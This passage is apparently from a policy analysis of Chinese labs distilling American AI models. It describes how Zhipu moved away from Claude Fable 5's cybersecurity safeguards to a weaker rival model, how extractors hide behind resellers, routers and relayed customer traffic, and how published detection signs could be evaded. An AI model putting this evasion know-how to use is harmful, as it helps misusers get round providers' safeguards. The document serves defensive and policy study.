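The advantage also shifts when a provider releases a better model, because the answers an extractor has already collected lose value. The provider can also give the new model stronger defences from the first day, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Zhipu's reported response shows why a good defence on one model may not stop an extractor.

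### Zhipu's switch away from Claude Fable 5

Zhipu wanted to improve the cybersecurity skills of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it. Its researchers used public collections of known software flaws to write "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. A strong American model would solve the challenges, another model would grade the solutions, and Zhipu could train on the results.

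Zhipu first tried to use Fable as the solver, but the collection worked badly because Fable has stronger safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests than Anthropic's other public models. Zhipu's employees then switched to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as the grader. Anthropic says they switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

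If the account is accurate, it is better evidence of displacement than a fall in traffic, which could have many causes. But Anthropic published no messages or logs to support it, and the account reflects well on Fable. The account also concerns safeguards against misuse, which refuse a whole class of dangerous requests. Someone who wants ordinary programming solutions might be refused much less often.

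Switching cost Zhipu little because it had to replace only the model that solved the challenges. Suppose a solution from Fable was worth $10 to Zhipu and one from the rival model $9, and that either cost $2 to obtain. Zhipu would gain $8 per solution from Fable and $7 from the rival. If Fable's safeguards raised the cost of a Fable solution to $6, the gain from it would fall to $4 and Zhipu would switch to the rival, leaving it only $1 per solution worse off than before. Raising the cost to $600 would not increase that loss.

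If the rival's model also cost $6 to extract, Zhipu could gain at most $4 from either model, so its loss would be $4 instead of $1. A provider can therefore protect its own model while doing little to slow the extractor, unless other strong models are equally hard to extract.

The weaker target can also be an older model from the same company. Anthropic could add Fable's safeguards to Opus 4.6 or stop selling it, but either would affect customers who chose that model for legitimate security work. By contrast, Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Restricting access that much protects a model well but excludes most of the people who would pay for it.

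Anthropic knew about Zhipu's use of the rival model partly because Zhipu had Claude grade that model's answers. If Zhipu had graded them with its own model, Anthropic might have seen only that the requests to Fable stopped.

### Routes that no single provider sees

In its study of the distillation supply chain, CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds: what a request asks for, who sends it, where it comes from, and how the sender behaves over time. A developer sees all four when someone uses its API directly, but extractors have several other routes, and each hides some of this evidence.

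| Route | What the model's developer sees | Who could identify the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Little or nothing | The cloud company |
| Commercial routing service | The request, under the service's account and address | The routing service |
| Router on the extractor's own machine | The request, and perhaps the extractor's address | No intermediary |
| Reseller of unauthorised access | The request, under a bought or false identity | The reseller, at least in some cases |
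| Relay of another laboratory's customers | Real customers' requests | The laboratory itself |
| Bought transcripts | The original user's request, but not the sale | The seller |

Cloud companies see the whole request but have less reason than the developer to look for distillation, because they earn money from many competing models. The large American platforms also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. A cloud company's contract with the developer may not make clear which of them is responsible for stopping a campaign. Privacy promises can limit what even the cloud company's own security staff may do with the data.

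A provider that promises to keep no logs can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but it can't search old requests for a pattern it has just discovered. A wider search like OpenAI's in July would miss any account whose exchanges the provider hadn't stored.

Routing services such as OpenRouter let a developer reach many companies' models through one connection. They help honest customers compare prices and keep working when one provider fails. They also send requests to several providers under their own credentials, so each provider sees only part of an extraction campaign and doesn't know who is behind it. OpenRouter has a setting that limits requests to models whose owners permit distillation, but the user has to turn it on. An extractor can also run free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own machine, so no outside routing company has a record of who sent each request.

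Resellers of unauthorised access, known in China as transfer stations, are a mature business. CNAS found that the most popular seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Two free Chinese programs, One-API and New-API, handle credentials, billing and the division of traffic for these resellers. A CNAS scan of the internet found a disproportionate number of them running in Hong Kong and Singapore. A reseller can hide its customers' identities and locations, but it has to pass on their requests for the model to answer them, so the wording of those requests is often the best evidence left.

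Even the wording of requests helps defenders little when a laboratory relays its own customers' requests, as Moonshot did when it passed off Claude's answers as those of its Kimi models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that revealed a coding program such as Claude Code, and sent some of those requests to Claude Opus. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, saved the sessions, and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model for free, and then extended the offer, to attract foreign programmers whose sessions it could use. The only evidence it gives for this motive is that most of the replaying began as the free period was ending, but companies often launch products with free trials for ordinary commercial reasons.

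Relaying customers' requests gives an extractor free, varied and realistic questions, but it exposes the customers' secrets to an American company. Anthropic found camera recordings of one person's movements in Chengdu among the requests Moonshot relayed. It thought the user who sent them was probably linked to the Chinese military. Requests from DeepSeek's customers contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Customers who learn of this may leave, and Anthropic thinks the practice probably breaks privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms.

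A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't contact the provider. SenseTime bought other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' conversations. By then, the provider has already answered what looked like an ordinary customer, and a ban can't recover the transcript.

MiniMax apparently went further and opened a proxy service of its own. The shell company behind it offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that the service existed to collect training data. The inference is reasonable, but a reseller of blocked American models would also have little reason to offer Chinese ones, which its customers could buy directly.

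### What providers can learn from one another

Suppose each of four providers investigates an unusual prompt template once 300 of its accounts use it. An extractor with 1,000 accounts can put 250 on each service and stay below every threshold. If the providers compared counts, they would see 1,000 accounts using the same template and could investigate together.

CNAS proposes that providers share a database of hashes, or fingerprints, of suspicious prompts. Two providers that calculated the same hash would know they had received the same template, without either revealing any customer's words. Internet companies already exchange hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

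Matching texts by an ordinary hash would catch only careless campaigns, because any edit changes the hash. Programs that give similar texts similar fingerprints would also catch light rewording, but they would produce more false matches.

American law slows such exchanges. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another, and the Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. The Act allows disclosure to protect the provider's "rights or property", but it isn't settled whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange cyber threat indicators, but it doesn't clearly cover distillation, because extractors abuse a commercial service instead of breaking into a network. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that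 allows companies to share signals other than message content.

The Frontier Model Forum has begun to help its members share information about distillation. CNAS considers it a plausible base for a faster system but noted in June that xAI, which makes Grok, was not a member. As long as one strong provider stays outside the forum, extractors can send it the traffic that members learn to block. CNAS also proposed admitting routing services to the forum for information sharing, since they have a reason to cooperate: they depend on access to American models.

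### The memorandum and the advisory

The White House addressed this problem on 23 April 2026 in memorandum NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four government commitments: to give AI companies information about the extractors and their tactics, help companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the aim as a coordinated defence.

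The first two commitments could help with attribution. A provider may know that a group of accounts shares a payment method, and an intelligence agency may know which company uses that method. The fourth commits the government only to "explore" measures. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, dismissed the plan as "governmental fist-shaking" that would not frighten Chinese laboratories.

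Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

The US government can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to it. But the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API access to a model as an item subject to export controls. A listed reseller might therefore still be able to buy answers lawfully, although many American companies would refuse to sell to it. CNAS proposes an emergency presidential order to close this gap.

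Enforcement against resellers has also been difficult. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its Azure platform. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Even a successful case in one country may not stop an operator from reopening elsewhere under another name.

September's joint advisory, AA26-251A, gives providers more practical help. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it the government's most detailed public account so far. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions in it: detecting suspicious activity, subtly changing the responses to suspected extractors, and comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and routing services. The third addresses extractors' automatic switching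 between routes, which means that those stopped by one provider appear as new traffic somewhere else.

Help Net Security lists some of the advisory's warning signs, including accounts that run day and night without human-like breaks, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Anyone, including extractors, may read and share the advisory. To look more human, an extractor could cut each account's activity from 24 hours a day to 16, but it would then need 50% more accounts to collect as much at the same hourly rate. Publishing the signs still helps smaller providers that have no investigators, and it makes extraction somewhat more expensive. But CNAS had warned in June that official guidance should leave out details that extractors could use as a "roadmap".

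The government has also tried to avoid restricting distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" for its role in open innovation and condemned only large-scale, covert campaigns. A rule based on that distinction would leave a developer free to distil its own model. It would be harder to apply to a small foreign company that buys a few thousand answers through a routing service and doesn't know where they come from.

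### How much data is enough

A provider doesn't have to stop every exchange if it can keep extractors from collecting as many as they need. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many that is for a frontier model, but DeepSeek's own work gives a rough scale. In January 2025, the company used about 800,000 samples to train a set of smaller models to reason like R1.

Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. It would have had to stop 99.5% of them to leave Alibaba with fewer than 800,000. Stopping 99% would have left about 1.5 million, nearly twice as many, and stopping 90% would have left about 15 million.

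The comparison is rough because an exchange differs from a sample. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, had its full reasoning, and selected good samples before training. An exchange with Claude may be only one step in a longer task, or a failed attempt. If a task takes 40 exchanges, 1.5 million exchanges cover only 37,500 tasks. DeepSeek's student models were also existing open models that mainly had to learn to reason through mathematics, programming and similar problems. A company that wants its best model to work on software for hours may need more examples, or fewer but much better ones.

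Counting tokens avoids part of this problem. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens in total. At Lambert's rate, 1.5 million exchanges would contain 14 to 38 billion tokens, two to six times the R1 total. But a coding agent resends the earlier conversation with each step, and if Lambert's estimate includes that repeated text, the amount of new material is much smaller.

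Anthropic's own research is consistent with this. It found that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than "those harvested in the campaigns described here". The campaigns for which Anthropic gave totals ranged from just over 400,000 exchanges, for Xiaomi, to 151 million, for Alibaba, so the statement could mean that fewer than 400,000 were enough or only that fewer than 151 million were. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, blocking questions on a sensitive topic doesn't fully prevent the related abilities from spreading, and Zhipu might have gained some cybersecurity skill from Fable's ordinary programming work.

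Such low requirements leave the provider very little time to respond. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, collecting 800,000 would take about six and a half hours. The extractor would need to have thousands of accounts ready, use a technique that worked on all of them, and remove the failures afterwards. But even a provider that finds a new technique within two days, which would be fast by most standards, may find it after the extractor has collected enough exchanges.

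The loss can also spread beyond the extractor. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has trained a model on American outputs, other Chinese developers can freely distil that model. They don't need access to Claude or GPT, so American providers can't see or block their requests.

### What the contest costs each side

A provider has to check all its traffic to find the small part that comes from extractors. Suppose a classifier adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each request. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, the provider spends ten cents per attempt. If the defence drives most extractors away and only one request in 10,000 is an attempt, it spends a dollar per attempt. A successful defence therefore looks more expensive over time, but if the provider relaxes it to save money or please customers, extractors may return.

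Blocking extractors also means refusing their money. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, Anthropic would have earned $5 million from each trillion tokens of paid traffic it turned away. It might have had to refund part of this, because some of the extractors used stolen cards. The defences also burden honest customers with wrongful blocks, identity checks and software that no longer works with the API. These customers gain little from the defences unless they value keeping the provider ahead of its competitors.

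Extractors pay for accounts and for the model's answers. The advisory describes how they reduce the cost of answers by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed price, so a buyer who uses all of it pays far less per answer than the average subscriber. If a $200 subscription allowed work that would cost $2,000 through the API, an extractor who used all of it would pay a tenth of the API price.

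Resellers spread the cost of bans across their customers. CNAS reports that CloseAI, a Chinese transfer station, lists "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. If a reseller with 10,000 customers loses $50,000 worth of accounts in a month, it can recover the loss by charging each customer $5 more. A distiller is only one of those customers. Most of the others want help with programming or translation, and their payments keep the network running whether or not anyone distils.

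Some routes bring in money while they collect data. Moonshot's customers paid for Kimi, so they may have covered part of the cost of Claude's answers. MiniMax's proxy service could charge for access and keep the exchanges. A vendor can sell the same transcript to several laboratories, so each pays only part of the cost of obtaining it.

But extra work and delay may hurt the extractor more than the expense. Its researchers have to search for new techniques, rebuild their software after each API change and check the results for deliberate damage. Delay matters because a model's answers are worth less once a better model is available. A defence that delays an extractor by three months can therefore be useful even if the extractor eventually gets everything it wanted.

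An extractor can stop collecting when it has enough data for its next model, while a provider has to keep up its defences for as long as it sells access. The provider is in its strongest position soon after it closes a whole class of techniques, because extractors then have to start searching again. They do best soon after they find a new technique, especially if blocking it would break honest customers' software.

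### How far distillation explains Chinese progress

The value of these defences depends on how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the laboratories' development strategy. Another Just Security article argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the April claims groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Chinese embassy in Washington told CNN that the country's development came from "its own dedication and effort as well as international cooperation", according to Eadicicco (2026), *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’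 campaign*. Neither statement includes evidence about particular models.

CNAS makes the most developed argument that distillation matters. It describes distillation campaigns as significant investments by capable companies in a highly competitive market, and concludes that running them would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't worthwhile. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. It adds that Chinese laboratories may depend on distillation because China has fewer specialised suppliers of expert training data than the United States.

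Investing in distillation doesn't show that a company has made it the core of its strategy. If the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate had all cost $15 per million, three laboratories would together have paid between $2.3 million and $6 million. CNAS itself puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. At those prices, a company could sensibly buy the data for a modest improvement.

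The pattern of abilities is also ambiguous. CNAS observed in June that Chinese models came closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This may be because programming skill is easier for extractors to copy. But a company with limited computing power would probably also work hardest on the skills that customers pay for, which would produce the same pattern.

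CNAS acknowledges that it can't separate these explanations. A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the two training runs would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI's measurements support the more limited claim that distillation meaningfully improved some public models on particular benchmarks.

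The advisory's details are weaker than its conclusion suggests. It lists American models that it says DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025. Most of the others also came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the list explains little about the original R1.

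The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable came out on 9 June, and in July Moonshot was already denying that it had used distillation to train K3, so data from the public version could have entered only the last weeks of training. Anthropic's September report mentions a single distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, and it describes only Zhipu's attempt on Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacked, from cloud platforms or intelligence, but they haven't published it.

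The advisory is right that the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost omits the cost of obtaining data. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what V3 cost to develop, but the omission doesn't show how much of the missing cost was for distillation.

Access to American models' outputs can't be the whole explanation. Many companies can buy answers from Claude or GPT, but few have produced models close to the frontier. A laboratory still has to do most of the work itself, including training a strong base model, running reinforcement learning and recognising which answers are worth keeping. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for three laboratories together, would be less than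 3% of that. This percentage doesn't measure the data's value, because a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect late in training.

NSTM-4 makes a more moderate claim than the advisory. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, it says that the resulting models don't fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. That fits the available evidence better. Distillation probably lets Chinese laboratories acquire certain skills sooner and more cheaply, though nobody has shown how many months sooner. American companies use Chinese models too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built a recent product on an open Chinese model. If that model had learned from Claude or GPT, some of the copied ability would have returned to the United States in a competitor's product.
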